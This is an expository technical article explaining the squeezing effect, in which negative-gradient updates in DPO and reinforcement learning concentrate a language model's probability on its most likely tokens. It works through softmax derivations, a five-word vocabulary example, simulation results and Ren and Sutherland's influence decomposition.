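# The squeezing effect: how pushing down unlikely responses concentrates a language model's probability on its most likely tokens

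## What is a negative gradient, and why does fine-tuning use one?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pre-train the network on a large body of writing, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Some fine-tuning methods only raise the probability of good responses. Others also lower the probability of responses that people, or other models, have marked as bad. Researchers use the term "negative gradient" for a training update that lowers the log-probability of a token or response. The squeezing effect is a side effect of such updates, and researchers discovered it because the probabilities produced by a popular fine-tuning method seemed puzzling.

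### From logits to the probability of a response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. In the notation of Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the network condenses the text into a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row per token, so each logit measures how well the hidden embedding lines up with that token's row. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

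$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit drops to −1 and the other two don't change, the third token's probability falls to about 0.035 and the other two tokens gain the probability it lost. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so when one token loses probability, at least one other must gain some.

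A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $L$ tokens, $y_l$ for its $l$-th token and $y_{<l}$ for the tokens before that one. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01 and log-probability of about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and lower values mean less likely responses. Responses of ordinary length have log-probabilities far below zero. In one set of runs in Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), the good responses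 in the training data started with an average log-probability of roughly −130, which corresponds to a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶. Even good responses have such low probabilities because a question has a vast number of acceptable answers, and each exact wording gets a tiny share of the probability.

A model can compute the log-probability of a given response without generating it. It computes each token's probability given the preceding tokens of the fixed text, even where it would have generated a different token itself. This is called teacher forcing. A mask hides the later tokens from each position, so the network can process the whole response in one pass. Teacher forcing works for any text, including text the model would practically never produce, so training can change the probability of such text too.

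### Supervised fine-tuning pushes only upward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt $x$ with an example response $y^+$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^+_l \mid x, y^+_{<l})$$

which is the negative log-probability of the example under teacher forcing. Training proceeds by gradient descent: at each step the optimiser changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lowering this loss means raising the log-probability of $y^+$. Other responses may lose probability along the way, since the total is fixed, but no term in the loss singles any of them out to be pushed down.

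Imitation of this kind has limits. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. They also point out that judgments about which of two responses is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each judgment yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the chosen response that the judge preferred, and the rejected response.

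The rejected response can be acceptable too. In one pair that Ren and Sutherland reproduce, a user has asked how to get cigarette odor out of a room, the assistant has asked what is going on, and the user wants to know what the assistant means. The chosen response is "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" The rejected response offers more help if the user describes the situation. SFT on this pair would train only on the chosen response.

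### How DPO pushes one response down

The older way of using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a separate reward model, which scores responses, to the recorded preferences. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same goal without the separate reward model. For any reward $r(x, y)$, the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has a known form:

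$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so a language model's own log-probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, already define a reward. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. What is left is the DPO loss:

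$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The chosen response is $y^+$, the rejected response is $y^-$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. The first term inside the brackets grows as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the reference model. The second term, which is subtracted, grows in the same way for the rejected response.

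The gradient of the loss shows what an update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, w\,(g^+ - g^-)\,\bigr], \qquad g^{\pm} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x)$$

The vectors $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A descent step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT would, and pushes down that of the rejected one. The downward push is the negative gradient. The weight $w$ is the logistic function of the rejected response's implied reward minus the chosen response's. It starts at one half, because the model and its reference are identical at the start of training, and shrinks towards zero once the model separates the pair well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate, an early hint that pushing down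 without restraint is risky.

The DPO loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities widens, and this gap can widen even when both log-probabilities fall. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.1$ for a small language model. With that value, if training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected response's by 10, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the loss is about 0.13. If the chosen response's log-probability instead falls by 10 and the rejected response's falls by 30, the expression is still 2 and the loss is the same.

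### Why push anything down?

DPO is one of many methods with a negative gradient. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common methods by whether they multiply the gradient of some response's likelihood by a negative number, and separately by whether they sample new responses from the model during training.

| Method | Draws fresh responses from the model | Negative gradient |
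|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | No | No |
| ReST (sample responses, keep the best, train on them as in SFT) | Yes | No |
| DPO and close variants such as IPO | No | Yes |
| REINFORCE and PPO (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, the negative sign comes from how methods process rewards. REINFORCE, the simplest method, scores a batch of sampled responses and normalises the scores, so poor responses end up below zero. The update then lowers their probability.

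Tajwar and colleagues compared these families on small artificial problems and on full-sized language models. Methods with a negative gradient, fresh sampling, or both tended to beat methods with neither, and the two had complementary benefits. The advantage was largest where the reference model seldom produced the best responses. There, raising the probability of good examples alone moved too little probability away from the bad ones. Where the reference model already gave good responses a high probability, plain supervised training could do well enough. The usefulness of a negative gradient therefore depends on how far the model has to move from the reference model.

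*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a sharper case. The developers continued SFT on responses from a fairly strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, and scores fell on every evaluation task. They then used DPO with the same responses as the chosen side of preference pairs and responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected side. This brought strong gains in mathematical and code reasoning. They conjecture that the model had already trained on better data than Qwen3 32B could supply, so imitating its responses no longer helped, but the contrast between strong and weak responses still carried useful information. If so, the gain depended on pushing down the rejected responses.

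DPO also remains in use for practical reasons. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) judges that reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better, but that DPO and similar methods are cheaper and much easier to run. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent recipe in which DPO directly follows SFT.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The loss can be computed on a pair of responses no matter who wrote them. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses are written by other models or by people. The same text can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. The research institute Ai2 built 378,301 preference pairs that were on-policy for its own SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) later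 trained a range of other models on those pairs, which were all off-policy for these models.

The line between on-policy and off-policy data is blurry in practice. Lambert notes that developers have called datasets on-policy when only some of the responses came from the model in question and the rest came from a larger pool of models. Data sampled once, before training starts, also become less on-policy as updates change the model. The distinction still matters because a model is likely to give its own samples a fairly high probability compared with other responses. It may not do so for responses from elsewhere, and Ren and Sutherland argue that in off-policy data the model probably gives both the chosen and the rejected response a low probability.

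### The missing probability

The chosen response's log-probability often falls during DPO training, even though half of every update pushes it up. The loss still decreases because the rejected response's log-probability falls further, which widens the gap between them. Razin and colleagues named the fall of the chosen response "likelihood displacement". *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that reported DPO lowering both probabilities.

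The loss allows this, as the example with falls of 10 and 30 shows, but that does not explain why it happens. *From r to Q* (2024) gave one early explanation. If we sample responses from the reference model and average the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over them, we get minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model to the trained one. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. So once training has changed the model at all, responses typical of the reference model must on average have become less likely. Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses first, which makes them typical of the reference model, and the paper therefore expects them to become less likely. In its experiment on summarising Reddit posts, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely when SFT came first, but without SFT the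 chosen response stayed above its starting level.

That argument covers which responses lose probability, but not which ones gain it. Ren and Sutherland tracked the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, along with a range of related responses, including rephrasings of both. None of the related responses became more likely during DPO either, so they asked, "where has the probability mass gone?"

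Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just twenty tokens, and no experiment tracks more than a handful. Each response also had so little probability to begin with that its fall leaves little for others to gain. The shift is easier to see one token at a time. If the log-probability of a 60-token response drops from −130 to −160, the average drop is 0.5 per token, so a typical token loses about 39% of its probability. The next-token probabilities at each position still sum to one, so other tokens must gain exactly what this one loses, even if they are not the tokens that make up sensible rephrasings.

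Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland of the University of British Columbia proposed an answer in a July 2024 preprint, which they called the squeezing effect. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper in 2025.

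## What happens to the other tokens when an unlikely token is pushed down?

Ren and Sutherland traced the missing probability to softmax. A single next-token prediction is enough to show the effect, so the explanation can begin with a few lines of algebra. Pushing a token $s$ down means lowering

$$\log p_s = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The right-hand side falls if the token's own logit $z_s$ falls. It also falls if any other logit rises, because the sum over the vocabulary then grows. The highest logit contributes most to that sum, so raising it slightly increases the sum more than raising any other logit by the same amount. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives this as the intuition behind the squeezing effect. Gradient descent moves in the steepest direction, so it lowers $z_s$ and raises all the other logits, the highest of them by the most.

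### One negative step on one prediction

To isolate the softmax, Ren and Sutherland reduce the model to its last layer. A fixed feature vector $\phi$ stands for everything the network has computed from the text so far, and training changes only the matrix that turns $\phi$ into logits. What remains is multi-class logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. Let $e_s$ be the vector with a 1 at token $s$ and 0 elsewhere. One negative gradient step on $s$ then changes the logits by

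$$\Delta z = h\,(p - e_s), \qquad h = \eta\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert\phi\rVert$ the length of the feature vector. The logit of $s$ falls by $h(1-p_s)$. The logit of every other token $i$ rises by $h\,p_i$, in proportion to the probability the token already has, so a token with probability 0.60 receives sixty times the increase of a token with 0.01. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for negative updates in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another.

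A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A token gains if its logit rises by more than the average, where each token counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

This is a first-order approximation, accurate for small steps. The average on the right works out to $h\,(C(p) - p_s)$, where

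$$C(p) = \sum_j p_j^2$$

is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is close to 1 when one token dominates and equals $1/V$ when $V$ tokens are equally likely. Substituting gives, for every token other than $s$,

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx h\,\bigl(p_i - C(p) + p_s\bigr)$$

and for $s$ itself

$$\Delta \log p_s \approx -h\,\bigl(1 - 2p_s + C(p)\bigr)$$

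So another token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds the cut-off $C(p) - p_s$. Tokens below the cut-off lose probability, even though the update did not target them and raised their logits.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, find the same cut-off, which they call the "watershed". They study on-policy distillation, in which a small model generates text and a larger one scores each token, so some tokens receive negative updates there too. They show that the most likely token always lies above the watershed. If the update pushes down that token, the watershed is zero or negative and, to first order, every other token gains probability.

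*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls a token a "peak" if $p_s \ge C(p)$ and a "valley" if $p_s < C(p)$, and later uses this division to sort the updates in reinforcement learning. By the same algebra, pushing down a peak leaves the cut-off at or below zero, so every other token gains probability. Pushing down a valley makes the cut-off positive, so other tokens can lose probability. The most likely token is always a peak, and the least likely is always a valley unless the distribution is uniform. $C(p)$ is also the average probability of a token drawn from the model, so a valley token is less likely than the model's average draw but not necessarily rare.

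### A vocabulary of five words

Suppose a model with a five-word vocabulary is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.60 for mat, 0.25 for floor, 0.10 for sofa, 0.04 for roof and 0.01 for moon. The collision probability is 0.434. The table gives the exact distribution after one negative step of size $h = 1$ on each word in turn.

| Word pushed down | Cut-off $C(p)-p_s$ | mat | floor | sofa | roof | moon |
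|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the step) | | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| mat | −0.166 | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| floor | 0.184 | 0.796 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| sofa | 0.334 | 0.726 | 0.213 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| roof | 0.394 | 0.705 | 0.207 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| moon | 0.424 | 0.696 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

Pushing down "mat" lowers its probability by 0.146 and raises the probability of each of the other four words, as one would naively expect, but "floor" gets more than three quarters of the total gain.

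Pushing down "moon" has a different effect. "Moon" starts with a probability of only 0.01 and loses less than 0.008, yet "mat" gains 0.096. The rest of that gain comes from "floor", "sofa" and "roof", which together lose about 0.089. More than nine tenths of the probability that moves to "mat" therefore comes from words that the training signal never marked as bad.

"Floor" is the second most likely word and has a quarter of the probability, but this is still below the collision probability, so it counts as a valley. Pushing it down also lowers "sofa", "roof" and "moon", though most of what "mat" gains now comes from "floor" itself.

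The last two rows are nearly the same for "mat", "floor" and "sofa". As $p_s$ approaches zero, the change in the logits of all other tokens is still $h\,p$, and the log-probability of each changes by about $h\,(p_i - C(p))$. Neither expression contains $p_s$, so the update sharpens the distribution in much the same way whichever unlikely token it rejects. Zhang and colleagues show that for a small step, the probability lost by the rejected token is between $h\,p_s(1-p_s)^2$ and twice that amount. This loss goes to zero with $p_s$, while the transfer among the other tokens does not. When they measured updates in real language models, low-probability tokens could likewise undergo large changes in log-probability but only small changes in probability.

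This sharpening resembles the effect of lowering a model's sampling temperature, but lowering the temperature multiplies all logits by the same factor, which also widens the gaps among unlikely tokens. A negative step adds $h\,p_i$, which is close to zero for every token in the tail. Unlikely tokens therefore shrink by nearly the same factor and keep their proportions to one another, and the gaps widen mainly near the top.

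### What holds for every distribution

A step of $h = 1$ is large, and first-order formulas can mislead for large steps. Ren and Sutherland avoid the approximation by working with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. For a token other than $s$ the ratio is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j\,\beta_j}, \qquad \beta_j = \begin{cases} e^{h(p_j - p_i)} & \text{if } j \neq s \\ e^{h(p_s - p_i - 1)} & \text{if } j = s \end{cases}$$

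The token gains probability if $\alpha_i$ exceeds 1, which happens when the average of the $\beta_j$ is below 1. Two guarantees follow for any starting distribution and any step size.

- **The rejected token loses probability.** For $i = s$ the corresponding factors are $\beta_j = e^{h(1 + p_j - p_s)}$ for the other tokens and 1 for $s$ itself. Since $1 + p_j - p_s$ is positive, all the factors except the last exceed 1. Their average does too, so $\alpha_s < 1$.
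- **The most likely of the other tokens gains probability.** No other token has a higher $p_j$, so none of the exponents $h(p_j - p_i)$ is positive, and the exponent for $s$ is negative. The average is below 1, and $\alpha_i > 1$.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) restates both results and builds on them. In summarizing the second result, Ren and Sutherland write that the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into the most likely output, but the proof shows only that this output gains some probability. How much it gains depends on the distribution.

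The ratio also yields a guarantee about the remaining tokens relative to one another. For any two tokens $i$ and $k$ other than $s$, the denominators cancel, and the odds after the step are

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_k'} = \frac{p_i}{p_k}\; e^{h(p_i - p_k)}$$

Of any two other tokens, the more likely one always gains relative to the less likely one. In the example, "mat" starts out 2.4 times as likely as "floor" and ends up 3.4 times as likely, whether the step pushes down "sofa", "roof" or "moon". Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. When the probabilities of all tokens except the rejected one are rescaled to sum to one, the entropy of the resulting distribution never rises as the step grows.

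Their result holds even when the update pushes down the most likely token. A step on "mat" raises all four alternatives, but it raises "floor" by 45% and "moon" by only 14%. The entropy of the full distribution can still rise, because the most likely token has lost probability. In this example, entropy rises from 1.06 to 1.18 after a step on "mat" and falls to 0.87 after a step on "moon". YSS and colleagues show that a small negative step on a valley token lowers this entropy, while one on a peak token tends to raise it.

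### Special cases and trends

The two guarantees don't cover most of the vocabulary. For the other tokens, Ren and Sutherland give two special cases and several trends, which they describe as general tendencies without proof. We can use the cut-off to see where each of these holds and where it needs qualifying.

If all $V$ tokens are equally likely, pushing down $s$ multiplies the probability of every other token by $V/(V - 1 + e^{-h})$. These tokens all gain the same amount, so no squeezing occurs. With 50 tokens and $h = 1$, the rejected token falls from 0.02 to about 0.0075, and each of the others rises from 0.02 to about 0.0203.

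At the other extreme, one token has most of the probability. Ren and Sutherland argue that all the others then lose probability because the dominant term far outweighs the rest of the sum. The cut-off shows how much probability is enough. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most likely token, and suppose the update rejects some other token. $C(p)$ is at least $p_1^2$, while the rejected token and any third token together have probability at most $1 - p_1$. Once $p_1$ exceeds about 0.62, $p_1^2$ is greater than $1 - p_1$, so every token other than the most likely one and the rejected one lies below the cut-off and loses probability. Pretrained language models often give one token more than 62%, for instance in the middle of a word or a fixed phrase.

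Between the extremes, several tokens can gain at once. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, pushing down the last token with a step of $h = 1$ raises the first to 0.39 and the second to 0.32, while the third and fourth fall. The paper's phrase "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer" describes this case well.

Ren and Sutherland's account describes nearly flat distributions less well. They expect the less likely tokens to fall when the distribution is slightly uneven. But if 50 tokens all have probabilities within ten per cent of 0.02, the cut-off is at most about 0.002, far below all of them, so a small step that pushes one of them down raises all the others. The less likely tokens start to fall only if the rejected token is much rarer than the rest or the step is large.

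Step size matters because it moves the cut-off. For a step of any size, the exact condition for a token to gain is

$$p_i > \frac{1}{h} \log\Bigl( \sum_{j \ne s} p_j\, e^{h p_j} + p_s\, e^{h(p_s - 1)} \Bigr)$$

For tiny steps the right-hand side equals $C(p) - p_s$. As $h$ grows, it rises towards the probability of the most likely token other than $s$, without reaching it, so fewer tokens gain probability when the step is larger. Any token below the first-order cut-off loses probability at every step size, so the 62% rule holds for large steps too. Pushing down "mat" raises all four alternatives at $h = 1$. At $h = 5$ "moon" loses, and at $h = 10$ only "floor" gains. A large enough step can therefore produce squeezing even when the token pushed down is the most likely one.

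This supports Ren and Sutherland's claim that larger learning rates and longer feature vectors amplify the effect. Both enter only through $h$, where the feature vector's length is squared, so doubling that length has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate.

Their last trend says that squeezing is worse when the rejected token is less likely. For the bystanders this is correct, and for a fixed distribution one can prove it. The new probability of any token other than $s$ is

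$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{h p_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{h p_j} - (1 - e^{-h})\, p_s e^{h p_s}}$$

and a smaller $p_s$ makes the denominator larger, so every bystander ends up lower. "Sofa" drops to 0.080 after a step on "floor" and to 0.070 after a step on "moon".

Ren and Sutherland also say that the most likely token gains more when the rejected token is rarer, but in a fixed distribution it gains less, because the same denominator applies to it. "Mat" reaches 0.796 when the step pushes down "floor" and only 0.696 when it pushes down "moon", which is rarer. The share of that gain that comes from bystanders is also larger for "moon", at 92% compared with 16% for "floor".

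### The logistic-regression simulation

Ren and Sutherland checked the analysis on a logistic regression with 50 classes, 5 features and a learning rate of 0.5. They drew the feature vector at random, took one gradient step, and compared the predicted probabilities before and after. As a control, they first took an ordinary upward step on class 21, which raised its probability and lowered those of the other classes. They then took three negative steps.

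The first experiment started from a flat prediction, with each class's probability near 0.02, and pushed down class 42. That class fell sharply, and the lost probability spread evenly over the others.

In the second case, they built a prediction that gave high probabilities to classes 5 to 11 and low ones to the rest, then pushed down class 11, the most likely. The probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were already fairly likely, and the other classes barely changed. They meant this peak case to represent on-policy data.

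The third step, meant to represent off-policy data, used the same starting prediction and learning rate but targeted class 42, which now had a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵. Class 11 rose steeply and every other class dropped, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had gained in the peak case. The two cases are directly comparable because only the target changed. The result also matches the cut-off, since class 11 is above it and the neighbouring classes are below.

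When they repeated the valley case with 1,000 classes, the pattern was stronger. They suggest this may be because the feature vector was longer, which made the effective step larger. They also argue that real vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens should show a noticeable effect even at small learning rates. The formulas do not support vocabulary size as a cause in itself, because they contain the probabilities and $h$ but not the number of tokens. A 50,000-token distribution with the same few likely tokens has almost the same $C(p)$ as a small one. A large vocabulary matters because most of its tokens are valleys at any given position.

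The steps in this simulation are also large. If the five features have typical values around 1, $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ is about 5 and $h$ is about 2.5. The simulation therefore confirms the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size in language-model training, where learning rates are far smaller, feature vectors are far longer, and changes build up over thousands of steps.

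Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reran all five cases, again with 50 and 1,000 classes, and report that the results reproduce the original observation. They describe the squeezing in their valley case as extreme, yet give a change of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and call the update effectively frozen. The formula gives changes this small when the top class already has nearly all the probability. If it has 0.99999, it can gain at most 0.00001 more. The log-probability of each of the others still falls by about $h$, so at $h = 1$ each loses more than 60% of its probability. Squeezing in a very peaked distribution therefore looks dramatic in a plot of log-probabilities, which is what the experiments on DPO mostly show, but negligible in a plot of probabilities.

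Zhang and colleagues tested the first-order formula. They drew random distributions over 100 tokens, applied one update to each, and compared the predicted and measured changes for every token. The two agreed closely.

### Repeated steps

Negative steps on an unlikely token do not shrink to zero on their own as training continues. An upward step on $s$ changes the logits by $h\,(e_s - p)$, which approaches zero as $p_s$ approaches 1, so supervised fine-tuning on a token slows down once the model predicts it. A downward step changes them by $h\,(p - e_s)$. As $p_s$ approaches 0, each step still lowers the logit of $s$ by nearly $h$, and it raises the logit of the most likely token by more as that token becomes more likely. Five steps of size 1 on "moon" take "mat" from 0.60 to about 0.98 and "floor" from 0.25 to about 0.016. About three quarters of the rise in "mat" comes after the first step,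 when "moon" has already dropped below 0.003 and has almost no probability left to lose.

DPO's gradient has a weight $w$ that weakens the downward push as it shrinks, but $w$ depends on the gap between the two whole responses rather than on how unlikely a particular rejected token has become.

Luo and colleagues trained a model on a toy problem with three classes and 1,000 dimensions. To imitate SFT, they first trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with class 0 as the correct label, then took repeated negative steps on class 1. During these negative steps, the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 fell and that of class 0 rose, although the updates targeted only class 1. Their analysis tracks the gap between the model's prediction and the label, $p - e_s$. Ordinary training shrinks this gap and negative steps enlarge it, in both cases fastest in the directions where the loss curves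 most steeply.

### From one prediction to a language model

The derivation assumes a single prediction with fixed features, and a negative update with no positive one beside it. Each assumption fails in DPO.

If the same prediction also receives an equally strong positive update on another token $c$, the two $h\,p$ terms cancel and the logits change by $h\,(e_c - e_s)$. The logits of every token other than $c$ and $s$ therefore stay the same.

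The features are not fixed either. Fine-tuning usually changes the layers that produce $\phi$, and every position in every text shares the same parameters. The prediction for a token therefore also changes with updates made at other positions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters during on-policy distillation. When an update included a single position, the token there moved in the direction theory predicts almost every time. Agreement declined as they added positions, and in full training updates it was only around 50%, which is chance level.

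That result concerns the safest prediction, that a token goes down when an update pushes it down and goes up when an update pushes it up. If influence from other positions can overturn this in half the cases, it can also overturn predictions about tokens the update doesn't target, which usually move less. The softmax algebra correctly describes how an update at one position affects the prediction at that position. In a real model, updates at every other position in the batch also affect that prediction, by amounts that depend on how strongly the network links one piece of text to another.

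## How does training on one response change the probability of another?

To calculate how a gradient step on one piece of text affects predictions for another, Ren and Sutherland work with two inputs. The model takes one gradient step on an updating example $x_u$ with label $y_u$, and they compare its prediction for an observed example $x_o$ before and after. Their per-step influence decomposition splits the change into three factors:

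$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

The left-hand side is a vector with one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The residual $G$, also a vector with $V$ entries, depends on the loss and sets the direction and strength of the push at $x_u$. The kernel $K$ is a $V \times V$ matrix that turns this push into changes in the logits at $x_o$. The adaptation matrix $A$, also $V \times V$, turns those logit changes into changes in log-probability.

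### Where the three factors come from

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the log-probabilities as their gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)\; \Delta\theta$$

In a network with $d$ parameters, this gradient is a $V \times d$ matrix. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits the gradient into $\nabla_z \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)$ and $\nabla_\theta z(x_o)$. Gradient descent sets the parameter change to $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss, and the chain rule splits that gradient too, this time through the logits at $x_u$. Putting the pieces together gives

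$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)}_{A}\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top}_{K}\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)}_{G}$$

The error is of order $\eta^2$ as long as the logits' gradients stay bounded, and developers usually clip gradients to limit their size. Ren argues that the first-order term dominates for one or a few steps, while the neglected terms may matter over a long run. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers normally fine-tune language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient and mix in gradients from earlier steps (momentum). Ren suggests adding momentum to the framework in later work.

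**The adaptation matrix** is $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\pi$ holds the current probabilities at $x_o$. Multiplying a vector of logit changes by $A$ subtracts their probability-weighted average from every entry, as in the single-token case.

**The kernel**, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the gradient of logit $i$ at $x_o$ and the gradient of logit $j$ at $x_u$. If the entry is positive, a step that raises logit $j$ at $x_u$ also tends to raise logit $i$ at $x_o$, and if it is negative, the step tends to lower logit $i$. When training changes only the last layer, the kernel is the identity matrix times $\phi_o^\top \phi_u$, the inner product of the two feature vectors. If the two inputs are also the same, this inner product is $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ and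 the decomposition reduces to the single-token formulas.

**The residual** for the ordinary cross-entropy loss is $G = \pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$, the current prediction minus the label. The minus sign in front of $\eta$ makes the step go from the prediction towards the label.

### Fours and nines

Suppose a classifier labels images as 4, 9 or 0, and training changes only its last layer. For one image of a 4, it gives these digits probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Let $\eta\,\phi_o^\top\phi_u$ be 0.5 for this image and an image of a 9. A training step on the first image then changes the second image's logits for 4, 9 and 0 by 0.2, −0.15 and −0.05.

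If the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.1 to "4", 0.8 to "9" and 0.1 to "0" for the image of the 9, the weighted average of these logit changes is −0.105. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives changes in log-probability of about 0.305, −0.045 and 0.055. The probability of "4" rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. The probability of "0" also rises slightly, although its logit fell, because the logit of "9" fell further. For an image whose features had a tenth of the overlap, every change would be about a tenth as large. If the overlap were negative, every change would have the opposite sign.

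Ren and Sutherland showed the same pattern on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier called LeNet. They trained it on one image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the changes visible. The probability of "4" rose for other images of a 4 and also for images of a 9, where "4" is wrong. The prediction barely changed for images that look quite different.

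These influences add up over many steps. Partway through training, the classifier gave images of a 4 an unusually high probability of being a 9. The pairs 3/5 and 5/8 showed a similar pattern. According to Ren's thesis, the pattern fades as training approaches convergence, so it would be easy to miss in a finished model.

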